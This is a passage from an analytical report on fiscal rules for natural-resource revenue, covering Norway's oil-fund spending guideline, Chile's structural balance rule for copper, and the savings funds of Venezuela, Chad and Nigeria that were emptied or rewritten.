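But the rule has worked as a way to save. The fund's real return has averaged about 4 percent a year since 1998, so governments that spent 4 percent or less of the fund each year could preserve its real value while new oil money added to it. Spending is also meant to rise under a bird-in-hand rule, though it rose much faster than anyone had planned.

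### Did the rule separate spending from the oil price?

Bjørnland and Thorsrud tested whether the rule had protected the Norwegian economy from swings in the price of oil. They suspected it had not after comparing Norway with Sweden, which is similar in many ways but imports its oil. When the oil price rose, Norway's mainland economy and public sector tended to grow faster relative to Sweden's.

Such a comparison cannot show causation, because oil prices often rise when the world economy is strong, and a strong world economy also helps Norwegian exporters. Earlier studies found that spending in Norway and other commodity exporters fell as a share of GDP during the boom of the 2000s, and attributed the fall to fiscal rules. Bjørnland and Thorsrud point out that the share could have fallen simply because the global boom raised GDP.

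To separate these effects, they built a statistical model from about 50 quarterly series covering 1983 to 2012, including output, wages and employment in many industries and several measures of public spending. The model summarizes the series with four underlying forces: world economic activity, the real price of oil, activity in Norway's petroleum sector, and activity in the rest of its economy.

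Bjørnland and Thorsrud then used assumptions about timing to decide which force caused a given change. They assumed that world activity can affect the oil price within the same quarter, that the oil price affects world activity only with a delay, and that events inside Norway are too small to affect either one immediately. An unexpected rise in the oil price that world activity does not explain therefore counts as an oil price shock. The model also allows Norway's response to each shock to change gradually over time, so they could compare the response to an equally large shock before and after 2001.

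Public spending, wages and employment rose after an oil price shock, and they rose more under the rule than in the decade before it. In 1998 and 1999, oil price shocks explained about 10 percent of the unexpected variation in public-sector output a year later. By the end of 2012, they explained more than 40 percent. The share they explained in the rest of the economy grew much less, to a little over 10 percent. Over the last decade of the data, oil price shocks raised public-sector activity increasingly more than private-sector activity.

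These percentages are the share of unexpected changes in public-sector output that the model attributes to oil. That share can be large even when the changes are small, so the percentages do not mean that a doubling of the oil price raised public spending by 40 percent.

The results were less clear when strong world demand had pushed up the oil price. The response of public-sector output and spending then ranged from slightly countercyclical to none at all, while public wages rose with the boom. The private economy grew more than the public sector, which would explain why the public sector had looked restrained in the earlier studies.

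Bjørnland and Thorsrud note that governments largely kept to the rule of spending about 4 percent of the fund. But the fund rose with the oil price for long periods, so a fixed share of it rose too. Governments spent less than 4 percent in good years, but these cuts were too small to offset the increase.

Bjørnland and Thorsrud also estimated what might have happened under other policies. If the public sector had kept responding to shocks as it did in 1997, when governments were trying to hold their use of oil money constant, spending would have done more to counter booms and slumps. If spending pressure had kept building at its 1997 to 2001 pace with no rule to restrain it, policy would have been more procyclical than it was, both in the boom of the mid-2000s and in the financial crisis. So the rule probably moderated spending. A stricter policy would have steadied the economy more, but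 Bjørnland and Thorsrud doubt that voters and parties would have accepted it while surpluses were growing.

The before-and-after design makes it hard to isolate the rule's effect, because Norway's central bank also adopted an inflation target in 2001. Adding interest rates and inflation to the model did not change the main result, but other changes may have mattered. The data also end in 2012, after a decade in which the oil price had tripled and the fund had grown from almost nothing. The same rule might behave differently once the fund is large and oil adds relatively little to it. Drawing on the study, a column from the Economic Research Forum (2018) recommends that oil exporters in the Middle East and North Africa apply a spending rule more flexibly so that it does not amplify the cycle.

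### What the IMF found

Vargas cites the study and uses yearly data up to 2024 to test how the structural non-oil balance responded to the state of the economy and the value of the fund. When the economy was 1 percentage point further above its normal level, the balance improved by about 0.45 percentage points, so fiscal policy tightened during booms. But when the fund's value rose by 10 percent of GDP relative to its trend, the balance worsened by about 0.24 points. Fuel prices had no measurable effect of their own.

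The first of these results is fragile because it rests on 23 observations and depends on how the state of the economy is measured. Using the mainland economy instead of the whole economy shrinks the estimate to 0.28, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but barely changes the effect of the fund's value.

Vargas concludes that the framework shields the budget from short-term swings in the oil price, a more favorable verdict than Bjørnland and Thorsrud's. Both findings can be right, because the oil price's effect on the budget has weakened as the fund has grown. In the 2000s, the fund was small and oil money was flowing in quickly, so high oil prices soon let the government spend noticeably more. The government still spends more when the fund grows, but most of that growth now comes from investment returns. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance, the fund gained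 more than NOK 4,700 billion between the start of 2024 and the start of 2026, and returns accounted for about 80 percent of the increase.

### Why governments kept to it

Norway has done better than the many resource-rich countries that dropped their rules after 2014, even though its rule has no legal force. One likely reason is that Norway already had a working tax system and a capable civil service when companies found oil in the North Sea. Ordinary revenue still funds most of what the state does, covering 79 percent of spending outside petroleum in the 2026 budget proposal. A government with that much other revenue can leave oil money alone and still pay salaries, which is much harder where oil supplies most of the budget. Bjørnland and Thorsrud likewise suggest that if Norway reacts less to oil prices than Mexico does, lower corruption and a more efficient bureaucracy may explain it better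 than the rule.

Agreement between the parties has also helped. Jens Stoltenberg's first government introduced the rule with broad support, a Conservative-led government made it stricter in 2017, and Stoltenberg presented the 2027 budget as finance minister. The Liberals and the Young Conservatives have asked for tighter limits. But Vargas describes growing calls to use more of the returns for welfare, climate policy and infrastructure.

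Norwegians can also easily check whether the government has followed the guideline. The ministry publishes the structural deficit, each correction used to calculate it, and the deficit as a percentage of the fund. Newspapers report that percentage on the morning of the budget, and an independent advisory committee evaluates the government's compliance. Landon and Smith also saw ease of checking as an advantage of fixed withdrawal rates.

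These explanations are hard to weigh against each other because they all describe the same country, but luck probably matters a good deal. A rule is easy to keep when permitted spending rises almost every year, and Norway's governments have rarely had to choose between the guideline and a painful cut. Even when the guideline was lowered from 4 to 3 percent, spending was already close to the new level. The hardest test would be a long period in which the fund stopped growing.

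### From oil prices to share prices

Norway's budget depends on the fund far more than it used to. The ministry calculated that fund money would cover 26.8 percent of spending in the 2026 proposal, up from 21.5 percent in 2024. The 26.8 percent figure is based on the structural deficit, which better shows how much the state relies on the fund in an ordinary year. The actual transfer would have covered about 21 percent, mainly because of the extra tax payment that year. By the structural measure, the proposal would have exceeded the Liberals' suggested limit of a quarter of spending.

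The ministry acknowledges that this makes the budget more vulnerable to a sharp and lasting fall in the fund's value. In 2025, the fund fell from above NOK 20,000 billion in February to just under NOK 18,000 billion in April, then recovered over the summer. The drop, about 10 percent, was almost as large as a full year of state spending. A lasting fall of that size would use up the ministry's safety margin, because spending equal to 2.7 percent of the fund becomes 3 percent if the fund shrinks by a tenth.

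The amount Norway can spend under the rule is now more exposed to financial markets than to oil income. The expected NOK 142 billion drop in petroleum income in 2026 reduced that amount by about NOK 4 billion a year, while a 10 percent fall in a fund worth NOK 20,500 billion would reduce it by more than NOK 60 billion. The fund has diversified the state's risk from one commodity to companies and bonds all over the world, but a much larger amount of permanent spending now depends on it.

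Gradual adjustment works well if markets fall and then recover, because the government can keep spending steady and let the percentage it withdraws rise above 3 for a few years. It works less well if prices stay low, because the state then keeps withdrawing too much from a smaller fund. Nicolai Tangen, who runs the organization that manages the fund, warned in 2026 of a lost decade for markets, and his managers have stress-tested the fund against a fall in AI shares. Stoltenberg has similarly said that stock markets could take many years to recover after a crisis like the 1973 oil shock (Moja Norwegia, *Norwegian government wants to amend the budget*).

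Suppose the fund starts at NOK 22,500 billion, earns nothing after inflation for ten years and receives no new oil money, while the government withdraws NOK 608 billion a year in constant prices. The fund would then hold about NOK 16,400 billion, and the same annual withdrawal would be 3.7 percent of it. To return to 3 percent, the government would have to cut withdrawals by about NOK 115 billion a year, or nearly a fifth. That is around 5 percent of the spending in the 2026 proposal. The cut would be unpleasant but hardly ruinous if the government spread it over several years.

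The real outcome would probably be milder while Norway still produces oil. In the 2026 proposal, petroleum income was larger than the transfer to the budget, so the government could have covered its withdrawals without selling any shares. But Vargas expects production to peak soon and then decline, and officials project that the aging population will widen the budget gap by about 6 percent of GDP by 2060.

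Vargas would keep the 3 percent guideline but add a ceiling on spending, for example by letting spending grow only as fast as the mainland economy's long-run capacity. The budget would then not automatically grow when share prices rose, and a fall would not force immediate cuts. Vargas also simulated the fund's value up to 2050 under many possible market returns and found that a non-oil deficit of about 5 percent of GDP would preserve its real value with 95 percent confidence. That figure is only an illustration, but the deficit for 2026 is 12.6 percent of mainland GDP, so even a much looser standard would require large changes.

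Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, reports that the risk of a sudden fall in the fund's value has started a debate in Norway about a spending rule and longer-term budgeting. Vargas expects resistance to any reform that voters see as limiting their access to the fund. The ministry has so far preferred the 2.7 percent margin, which needs no new rule, but it has also suggested studying other ways to apply the guideline when the fund's value changes sharply.

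## Chile's rule for copper revenue

Chile began planning its budget around a long-run copper price in 2001, the year Norway adopted its guideline for oil money. Norway's spending limit depends on the size of its fund, while Chile's depends on an estimate of what the state would collect if copper sold at its long-run price and the economy were running at its normal level. Economists still recommend Chile's rule because it helped the country build up large savings and use them in the financial crisis of 2009. But the government missed its targets in 2023, 2024 and 2025, even though copper was booming in 2025.

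Chile depends less on copper than many oil exporters depend on oil. Mining supplied 9.6 percent of central government revenue in 2025, according to *Indicador del Balance Cíclicamente Ajustado* (2026), a yearly report by Dipres, the finance ministry's budget office, on how it calculates the cyclically adjusted balance. Most of the rest came from ordinary taxes, where the recent trouble began.

### How the calculation works

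Dipres starts from the actual budget balance and removes the revenue that exists only because copper is expensive or the economy is booming. It calls this amount the cyclical adjustment:

*structural balance = actual balance − cyclical adjustment*

In a slump the adjustment is negative, so subtracting it adds back the revenue that the state has temporarily lost.

Outside experts provide the long-run values. Each member of the copper committee forecasts the price for each of the next ten years and averages the results. Dipres discards the highest and lowest averages, takes the mean of the others and rounds it to the nearest cent. The result is the reference price for the coming budget. Members of another committee forecast the factors behind economic growth, and the finance ministry uses their forecasts to estimate the trend in non-mining output.

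A July 2026 decree, the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Aprueba metodología, procedimiento y publicación del cálculo del Balance Estructural* (2026), sets the current rules for the committees. Each committee should have at least 20 members, who serve unpaid and normally for no more than six years in a row. Ministers, members of Congress and most state employees may not join. The finance minister can replace a member whose forecasts are persistently far off, but must first consult the fiscal council, an independent public body.

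Suppose a state collects 90 in ordinary taxes when the economy is at its trend and 10 from copper when the price equals the reference price of $4 a pound, so its structural revenue is 100. If its target is a structural deficit of 1, it can spend 101. Suppose also that copper revenue rises or falls by 8 for every dollar the price rises or falls.

| | Copper at $5 | Copper at $4 | Copper at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
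| Ordinary taxes | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Copper revenue | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Spending | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Actual balance | +7 | −1 | −9 |
| Cyclical adjustment | +8 | 0 | −8 |
| Structural balance | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Spending is the same at all three prices. At $5 the state has 7 left over to save, and at $3 it must draw 9 from its savings or borrow it. A recession has the same effect as a low copper price. If ordinary taxes fell from 90 to 87 because output was below its trend, the calculation would add back the 3 and the state could still spend 101. Dipres assumes that changes in output affect some taxes more than others. When output is 1 percent above its trend, it expects sales taxes to be about 1 percent higher than normal and annual income tax about 1.6 percent higher.

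How much the state can spend depends heavily on the reference price, and even independent experts can become too optimistic about it when copper is expensive. If the experts in this example raised it from $4 to $4.50, the state could spend 4 more every year even if the market price had not moved. The real committee's estimate rose from $3.31 for the 2022 budget to $4.38 for the 2026 budget (Acevedo and Cifuentes, *La Herencia Fiscal del Gobierno de Boric*, 2026). Roughly half of that increase was inflation. A one-cent change in the reference price has moved structural revenue by $34 million on average, according to Dipres' *Para perfeccionar la regla fiscal* (2026). At that rate, the higher estimate allows Chile to spend about $3.6 billion more a year, or about 1 percent of GDP.

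The rule determines how Dipres measures the balance, but every new government sets its own targets by decree. A government that targets a large structural deficit and meets that target has complied with the rule.

### The funds and the 2009 drawdown

The government announced the rule in 2000 and at first followed it voluntarily, aiming for a structural surplus of 1 percent of GDP. The Fiscal Responsibility Law of 2006 then required each president to publish targets and created two funds. The Pension Reserve Fund holds savings to help pay for state-backed pensions as the population ages. The Economic and Social Stabilization Fund takes in most of what remains of a large budget surplus and covers deficits when revenue falls.

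The average copper price rose by 83 percent in 2006. In 2007 copper sold for an average of about $3.20 a pound, while the reference price was $1.21. The government saved most of the difference and ran actual surpluses of more than 7 percent of GDP in both years. By the end of 2008 the stabilization fund held about $20 billion.

Many Chileans wanted the government to spend the money. In 2006 hundreds of thousands of secondary school students went on strike for better schools and free bus travel. In November 2008 public employees struck for higher pay, and marchers in Santiago burned an effigy of the finance minister, Andrés Velasco. He and President Michelle Bachelet kept to the policy, and both were unpopular for it.

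By then the financial crisis had reached Chile, and the price of copper had fallen by about two-thirds in half a year. In 2009 the government withdrew about $9 billion from the stabilization fund, a little over 5 percent of GDP. The money helped cover the lost revenue and a stimulus package that included cash payments to poor families. The fund still held about $11 billion at the end of the year. When Bachelet left office in March 2010, more than 80 percent of Chileans approved of her, but her coalition had just lost the presidential election, so its opponents inherited the remaining savings.

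This is the strongest evidence for the rule, because Chile saved during a boom despite heavy pressure to spend and had the money when it needed it. But the government had lowered its surplus target before the crisis, and in 2009 it spent more than even the looser target allowed. Copper was also back above $3 a pound by the end of 2009, so the fund had to cover only a brief fall in revenue.

### From savings to debt

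*Avances metodológicos e institucionales de la regla fiscal en Chile 2022-2025*, by Acevedo, Valdivieso and other Dipres economists (2025), compares the structural balance with the government's targets for every year from 2001 to 2021. Governments met or beat the target in 14 of the 21 years, but in five of those 14 they complied only because they had changed the target. They met or beat the targets that each government first announced in only nine years.

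Central government debt rose over the same period, from less than 5 percent of GDP in 2007 to 36.4 percent in 2021. The rule had no debt limit. It also had no escape clause, so a government facing an emergency had to change its target or miss it.

Both things happened after October 2019, when mass protests over inequality and the cost of living broke out across Chile. President Sebastián Piñera's government promised more social spending, and the pandemic arrived a few months later. Public spending rose by more than 40 percent after inflation, mostly because of an emergency income that reached 15 million people in the second half of 2021. The government loosened its targets considerably in October 2020. Acevedo and Cifuentes consider these pressures unavoidable, but Matías Acevedo was Piñera's budget director at the time, so he is not a neutral judge.

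The government took about $10 billion from the stabilization fund in 2020 and 2021, which reduced it from about $12 billion to about $2.5 billion. It also drew on the Pension Reserve Fund, which fell from about $11 billion to about $7.5 billion. Debt still rose by at least 4 percent of GDP in each of those years. The savings paid for only part of the response, and Chile could borrow the rest because lenders still trusted it.

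The emergency spending then ended. In 2022, the first year of Gabriel Boric's presidency, spending fell by 23 percent and Chile had a structural surplus of 0.5 percent of GDP. These figures overstate Chile's fiscal discipline. Acevedo and Cifuentes calculate that spending unrelated to the pandemic still grew by about 4 percent, and lithium revenue inflated the surplus. The price of lithium had risen ninefold since 2020, and because the formula did not yet adjust for lithium, it counted the whole windfall as normal revenue.

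### Three missed targets

Boric's government issued three decrees in three years, each with looser fiscal targets than the last. President José Antonio Kast, who took office in March 2026, set new targets in June.

| Decree | Structural deficit allowed in 2025 (% of GDP) | Allowed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none set | 0.3 |
| Revision in force by January 2024 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Revision of May 2025 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
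| June 2026 (new method) | – | 2.6 |

The 2025 revision was the first made under a provision for extraordinary circumstances that Congress added to the law in 2024. The government cited errors in its own revenue forecasts as one of those circumstances.

Chile missed even the looser targets. The results below, given as percentages of GDP, come from *Claves del Informe de Finanzas Públicas de segundo trimestre* (2026), an analysis by USS, a Chilean university.

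| Year | Target deficit | Structural deficit | Revenue in the budget | Revenue collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 | 2.7 | close to the result | close to the forecast |
| 2024 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 21.9 |
| 2025 | 1.1, later 1.6 | 3.7 | 24.5 | 21.4 |

The published figure for the 2025 deficit has changed several times. In October 2025 officials still expected 2.2 percent. Dipres' *Informe de Finanzas Públicas Cuarto Trimestre 2025* (2026) gave a preliminary result of 3.55 percent in February 2026, and the final calculation in May raised it to 3.7 percent. The new method, which the government introduced soon afterward, gives 3.1 percent. Chile missed its original target by at least 1 percentage point according to the October forecast, and by at least 2 points according to each later figure.

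### Revenue that did not arrive

The miss in 2023 was small and happened because the government spent slightly more than planned. In 2024 and 2025, the government missed mainly because it expected far too much revenue. The 2024 budget assumed that revenue would grow by 5.7 percent after inflation, more than twice as fast as the economy, but revenue grew by about 1 percent. Dipres then based the 2025 budget on an estimate of 2024 revenue that was too high, and assumed growth of 8.5 percent from that level.

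Part of the error came from treating a windfall as permanent. During the pandemic, Chileans received about $80 billion from emergency payments and early withdrawals from their pension accounts. They spent much of it, which raised tax receipts in 2021 and 2022, and the lithium boom raised revenue further. Forecasters took too long to remove these effects from their estimates.

The government also expected too much from a new law against tax evasion. It estimated that the law would eventually raise 1.5 percent of GDP a year, while the IMF's experience with similar reforms suggested about 0.5 percent. Dipres has since cut its estimate for 2026 from 0.73 to 0.12 percent of GDP, according to the *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026) by the fiscal council, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo.

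Spending in 2025 was 1 percent of GDP lower than the budget had planned, partly because GDP was larger than expected. The government held back some spending, but far too little to make up for the missing revenue. The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo (2025) told Congress in October that the revised target was out of reach and that it saw no further cuts to meet it.

These errors arose in a part of the calculation that Chile had not made independent. Independent committees estimate the price of copper and the trend of the economy, but finance ministry officials forecast ordinary tax revenue. This matters for AI-derived revenue because much of it would also come through ordinary taxes. A government would find it hard to separate the temporary part of that revenue, because AI has no single market price for experts to forecast.

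### The problem with Codelco

Codelco, the state mining company, accounts for a smaller part of the 2025 miss. It pays taxes and dividends to the treasury, and Dipres had to decide how much of this money was temporary. Until 2026, Dipres multiplied the amount of copper Codelco sold by the gap between Codelco's selling price and the reference price. This method assumed that every extra dollar from a higher price went straight to the treasury.

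In practice, Codelco keeps some profits to reinvest, defers some taxes and pays dividends later. In the last quarter of 2025 it sold 351,000 tonnes at an average of $5.45 a pound, $1.36 above the reference price. The formula therefore treated about $1.05 billion as temporary revenue. But Codelco had transferred only about $0.5 billion, so its contribution to structural revenue was roughly minus $0.56 billion, and higher copper prices made Chile's finances look worse. Over the whole year, the formula counted only 4 percent of Codelco's payments as structural revenue.

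An expert commission had warned about this weakness in 2011. It did little harm while copper stayed near the reference price, but it became serious when the price rose to record levels. In 2025 the actual deficit was 2.8 percent of GDP, while the preliminary structural deficit was 3.55 percent. Dipres attributed about 60 percent of the gap to the Codelco adjustment.

The July 2026 decree replaced the formula with one that starts from the money Codelco actually pays:

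*structural revenue from Codelco = actual payments × (reference price ÷ market price)^e*

Here *e* measures how strongly the payments react to the copper price. The finance minister sets its value after presenting it to the fiscal council. The result can no longer be negative when Codelco has made a payment. If *e* were 2, for example, the new formula would have counted about 82 percent of Codelco's 2025 payments as normal revenue and reduced the structural deficit by about 0.4 percent of GDP.

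The distortion was real, but correcting it does not bring the 2025 deficit down to the original target. The new method's changes together lower the deficit by 0.6 percentage points, to 3.1 percent, which is still almost three times that target.

### The June 2026 decree

On June 9, 2026, Kast's government gave up its plan to eliminate the structural deficit by 2030. The decree it signed that day allows a deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP in 2026, 1.8 percent in 2027 and a little less each year until it reaches 1.5 percent in 2030. It also keeps the prudent debt limit of 45 percent of GDP that Boric's government had introduced. The finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, said that the state's finances were worse than the new government had expected, according to the Ministry of Finance. He also acknowledged that events might push debt above 45 percent in some year (Alonso 2026, *El nuevo escenario fiscal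 de Quiroz*).

The new method made the first target much easier to reach. In May, Dipres forecast a 2026 deficit of 3.7 percent under the old method and 2.8 percent under the new one, a difference of 0.9 points without any change in taxes or spending. By July the forecast had fallen to 2.6 percent, which was the target. USS attributes this drop to spending restraint worth 0.2 percent of GDP and slightly higher structural revenue. *Hacienda proyecta que déficit fiscal estructural 2026 será menor a la meta* (Alonso, 2026) reports that the government lowered its forecast again in October, to 2.3 percent, even though it now expected the economy to grow by only 0.7 percent.

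*Informe de la oposición calcula que cambio metodológico impulsado por Hacienda* (Valdenegro, 2026) reports that an analysis by the opposition think tank Rumbo Colectivo likewise found that the method greatly reduces the 2026 deficit and shrinks the misses of 2023 to 2025. Boric's budget office had pointed out the Codelco problem in February, before Kast took office, and the fiscal council had recommended several of the corrections, so the government did not invent the change to suit itself. Still, a 2.6 percent deficit in 2026 is not comparable with the old targets, because it would be around 3.5 percent by the old measure.

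The targets look harder to meet in later years. In the July forecasts, spending already required by law and contracts exceeds the level consistent with the targets every year from 2027 to 2030, by 0.2 to 0.5 percent of GDP in the main scenario. If the government does nothing, debt will pass 45 percent of GDP in 2029. USS notes that much of the adjustment would have to come in 2028 and 2029, when Chile holds local and presidential elections. According to Alonso (2026), in *Escenario fiscal de mediano plazo sigue demandando fuerte ajuste de gasto*, the gap remained in all three official scenarios in the October forecasts.

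The targets also leave little chance of refilling the stabilization fund. A government that runs a structural deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP has an actual surplus only if temporary revenue exceeds 2.6 percent of GDP. In 2025, with copper at record prices, temporary revenue calculated by the old method was 0.9 percent of GDP. Chile now uses extra copper money to borrow less, whereas in the boom of the 2000s it aimed for a structural surplus and so could save nearly all of it.

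The treasury's financial assets rose by $5.6 billion in August 2026, to $24.9 billion. But most of the increase came from new borrowing, according to CNN Chile's *Déficit fiscal baja a 1,8% del PIB mientras los activos del tesoro*. In July, USS put the treasury's assets for the year at 4 percent of GDP, below the 5 to 7 percent that the IMF suggests, and debt at more than ten times those assets.

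### What the fiscal council can enforce

Congress created the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo in 2019 to replace a purely advisory council, and gave it more duties in 2024. Dipres must send it the spreadsheets behind each calculation of the structural balance at least five working days before publication. The council checks the arithmetic, observes the opening meetings of the expert committees and gives an opinion on each government's targets. It also publishes its own debt forecasts and reports to Congress.

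The council cannot reject a budget, set a target, order a spending cut or punish a minister who ignores it. If the ministry wants to consult the experts again during the year because it expects a large change in the copper price or the economy's trend, the council has five working days to comment, and its opinion is not binding. The government must propose corrective measures after missing a target, but as of July 2026 no regulation set procedures and deadlines for them. The council considers such a regulation necessary for the rule to be credible.

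The council verifies that Dipres has applied the method correctly, but its formal checks also leave out the ministry's methods for forecasting revenue, and those forecasts caused most of the recent trouble. It also has to accept some unpublished data as given. It approved the calculation for 2025 because the calculation was correct. It could only warn that the revenue estimates were too high, which it did repeatedly.

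The June 2026 report shows how the council uses publicity instead. The government had announced a $479 million cut at the health ministry. The council pointed out that the same official report recognized $1,363 million of additional health spending pressure, so the ministry might end up spending more. It asked Dipres to track each month whether the promised cuts took place. A month later, USS found that Dipres had adopted several of the council's technical suggestions, including a new method for forecasting debt, but not the monthly tracking.

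### Did the rule fail?

If the purpose of the rule is to limit deficits, it has failed for most of the period since 2009. Governments have changed targets that became inconvenient and often missed the new ones. The council sees a persistent fiscal deterioration over two decades, which it blames on laws that committed the state to new spending based on optimistic revenue estimates. El Dínamo's *Hacienda* (2026) reported in November that debt in September already exceeded the ministry's year-end forecast. The council now estimates a more than 50 percent chance that debt will pass 45 percent of GDP within three years, according to Cooperativa.cl's *CFA* (2026).

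A more favorable view is that the rule made the failure visible. A government that looked only at its actual balance in 2025 would have seen a deficit of 2.8 percent of GDP and might have blamed bad luck. The structural calculation showed that copper was unusually expensive and that the underlying position was worse, which is still true under the corrected method. Anyone can check the result, because Dipres publishes its data and code. The July 2026 decree also requires Dipres to keep a record of each year's final result as originally calculated, so that later changes of method cannot erase a missed target.

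But the warning often came too late to be useful. Officials' estimate of the 2025 deficit rose from 2.2 percent in October to 3.55 percent in February, after the year had ended and the money had been spent. USS considers the July 2026 report an improvement because it compares the government's targets with its spending commitments for several years ahead.

It is harder to establish whether the rule kept debt lower than it would otherwise have been. It very probably did in the 2000s, when the government saved a windfall that protesters and many politicians wanted to spend. The evidence for the years since is weak. Javiera Martínez, Boric's budget director, pointed out that debt stayed at 41.7 percent of GDP in 2025, the first year in almost two decades that it did not rise, and that it was below every scenario the council had published when Boric took office. But she was defending her own record,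 and a stronger peso and higher nominal GDP contributed to the result. The council's scenarios also assumed that the rule would remain in place, so they cannot show what would have happened without it.

Publicity seems to have been a weak deterrent. Acevedo and Cifuentes found that interest rates on Chile's government bonds stayed fairly stable between 2022 and 2025 while the government missed its targets, so lenders did not penalize it much. Even so, the state spent 57 percent more on interest in 2025 than in 2021, after inflation. The comparison with the 2000s suggests that the target matters more than the formula. Chile calculated its structural balance in both periods, but built up a buffer only while its governments were willing to aim for a surplus.

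## Funds that were emptied, bypassed or rewritten

Chile's governments kept their formula but loosened its targets. Other governments have changed their rules, spent savings that no law protected, stopped making deposits, or promised a fund's income to voters, who came to rely on it. Russia drew on its reserves in two slumps, as it had planned to, and has since used them to help pay for a war.

### Rules rewritten by the governments they bound

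Venezuela created a stabilization fund, the FIEM, in 1998, near the end of Rafael Caldera's presidency. Caracas Chronicles' *The Tragically Forgotten FIEM* (2005), a post on a blog critical of Caldera's successor, Hugo Chávez, credits the idea to the economist José Toro Hardy and to Luis Giusti, who ran the state oil company. The original rule required the government to save any oil income above the average of the previous five years.

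That rule requires the government to save the most when saving is least popular. Suppose oil sells for $20, $25, $30, $40 and $50 in five successive years, an average of $33. If the price then reaches $60, the government is richer than ever but has to save $27 of every $60 it receives.

Chávez took office in 1999, and his government soon changed the formula. Ossowski reports that in 1999 and 2000 the government could make the required deposits only by borrowing at a higher interest rate than the fund earned, and that it suspended the fund's operations for a time. The fund's design was partly to blame, because the required deposit depended on oil income and not on whether the budget was in surplus. One modelling study that Ossowski cites concluded that the fund had made the economy more volatile. A 2000 law made the fund part of a new system of financial administration, but according to *The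 Political Economy of the Budget Process*, an Inter-American Development Bank note on Venezuela, officials kept preparing and carrying out budgets much as before.

The only figures for the fund's later history come from a weak source, the consumer finance site SuperMoney. Its *Macroeconomic Stabilization Fund (FEM)* puts the balance at $7.1 billion in December 2001 and says the government used more than $6 billion to cover deficits in 2003. By November 2018 only $3 million was left.

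The withdrawals are easier to defend than the government's failure to refill the fund afterward. A strike at the state oil company had stopped most production for about two months in the winter of 2002–2003, and stabilization funds exist to cover such losses. But oil prices then rose for most of the next five years, and the government put its oil money into Fonden, a new fund that it could spend outside the ordinary budget. By January 2009 the old fund could not have paid for a week of public spending, according to Caracas Chronicles' *FIEM Fatale* (2009). When the price crashed again in 2014, Venezuela had almost nothing set aside. A full fund would have given the government time. But Caracas Chronicles' *A Parallel Universe Where FIEM Wasn't Gutted* (2015) goes too far in arguing that the lack of savings, and not the price of oil, explains the country's economic collapse, since price controls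 and falling oil production also did great damage.

Chávez could change the rule because nobody outside the government could stop him. Chad's oil law was supposed to have an outside enforcer. The World Bank agreed to help finance a pipeline from Chad's landlocked oil fields through Cameroon to the coast, and in return Chad passed a law in 1999 that set out how it would use the revenue. The oil companies would pay Chad's share into an escrow account in London. Out of every $100 in royalties, $10 would go to a savings fund for future generations, $72 to priority sectors such as health, education and roads, $4.50 to the region that produced the oil, and $13.50 to the general budget. A committee that included members of civil society had to approve the priority spending.

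Oil began to flow in late 2003, earlier than planned and at much higher prices than expected. The Chadian government's annual revenue rose from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, according to *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. Meanwhile, war in neighboring Darfur was spilling over the border and rebels were preparing to attack the capital, so President Idriss Déby wanted money for the army.

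On December 29, 2005, after the World Bank refused to renegotiate, Chad changed the law on its own. It abolished the savings fund and moved the $36 million in it to the budget. It also added security to the priority sectors, and according to the Mail & Guardian it raised the share of revenue exempt from the committee's approval from 15 to 30 percent. Oil & Gas Journal's *The Chadian experiment* pointed out that the amendments also allowed future governments to change the list of priorities by decree, without parliament.

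The Bank responded within about a week by freezing the escrow account and suspending roughly $124 million in development funds, a figure from Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). But the freeze worked only as long as the oil companies kept paying into the account. Crisis Group reports that Chad threatened the companies, and the Independent Evaluation Group found that the companies stopped paying for a time at the government's request, with the lenders' permission.

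The Bank then accepted the end of the savings fund. In July 2006 Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its whole budget on the priority sectors, which no longer included security. It spent about 58 percent on them in 2007. In September 2008 Chad repaid the outstanding $65.7 million of its oil-related loans at the Bank's request, and the Bank ended its involvement in the country's oil revenue.

The Independent Evaluation Group blames the outcome mainly on the government's lack of commitment, but also calls the arrangements too rigid and detailed. It believes that the priority sectors received more money than they would have without the Bank. Chad's government blames the security crisis. The crisis was real, and Crisis Group notes that oil money helped the government defeat the rebellion in 2009. Robert Bates, a political scientist at Harvard, told the Mail & Guardian that Chad had done exactly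 what one would expect of a government with no "commitment technology", a device that would force it to keep its promises. The Bank's loans served as such a device while Chad was poor, but Chad could do without them once oil brought in more than all foreign aid combined.

Chad is still trying to build a buffer. The IMF's *Chad Selected Issues* (2024) proposes that the state keep liquid assets worth at least 5 percent of GDP and cut its net debt to 28 percent. *Designing Oil Revenue Management Mechanisms*, a World Bank simulation, finds that a well-designed rule could shield Chad's budget from the oil price, but it assumes the government always obeys the rule. In 2025 Chad asked the IMF for another four-year loan program, with both its oil revenue and its foreign aid at risk (IMF, *Request for a Four-Year Arrangement Under the Extended Credit Facility*, 2025).

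### Nigeria's account without firm legal backing

Nigeria's federal government set up the Excess Crude Account in 2004 to save oil revenue. Each budget assumed an oil price, and the extra revenue from any higher price went into the account. Because the account was an administrative arrangement, the government could spend the savings without repealing a law.

The federal government did not own all of this money, because the constitution puts oil revenue into a common pool that it shares with the 36 states and the local governments. State governors sued, arguing that holding back part of the revenue was unconstitutional. The federal government preferred to bargain, and from time to time the two sides agreed to divide some of the savings. This exposed the account to the voracity effect, as rival governments competed for the same savings.

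The account held about $20 billion at the end of 2008 and less than $4 billion by the middle of 2010. As in Venezuela, the first withdrawals were justified, because the financial crisis had cut the price of oil. But oil then sold for more than $100 a barrel for most of 2011 to 2014, and when the price crashed, the account held only about $2 billion. Governments had used the rest for fuel subsidies, power plants and extra payments to the states. By 2025 the balance was about half a million dollars. A sovereign wealth fund that Nigeria created by statute in 2011 has lasted better, but it started with only $1 billion.

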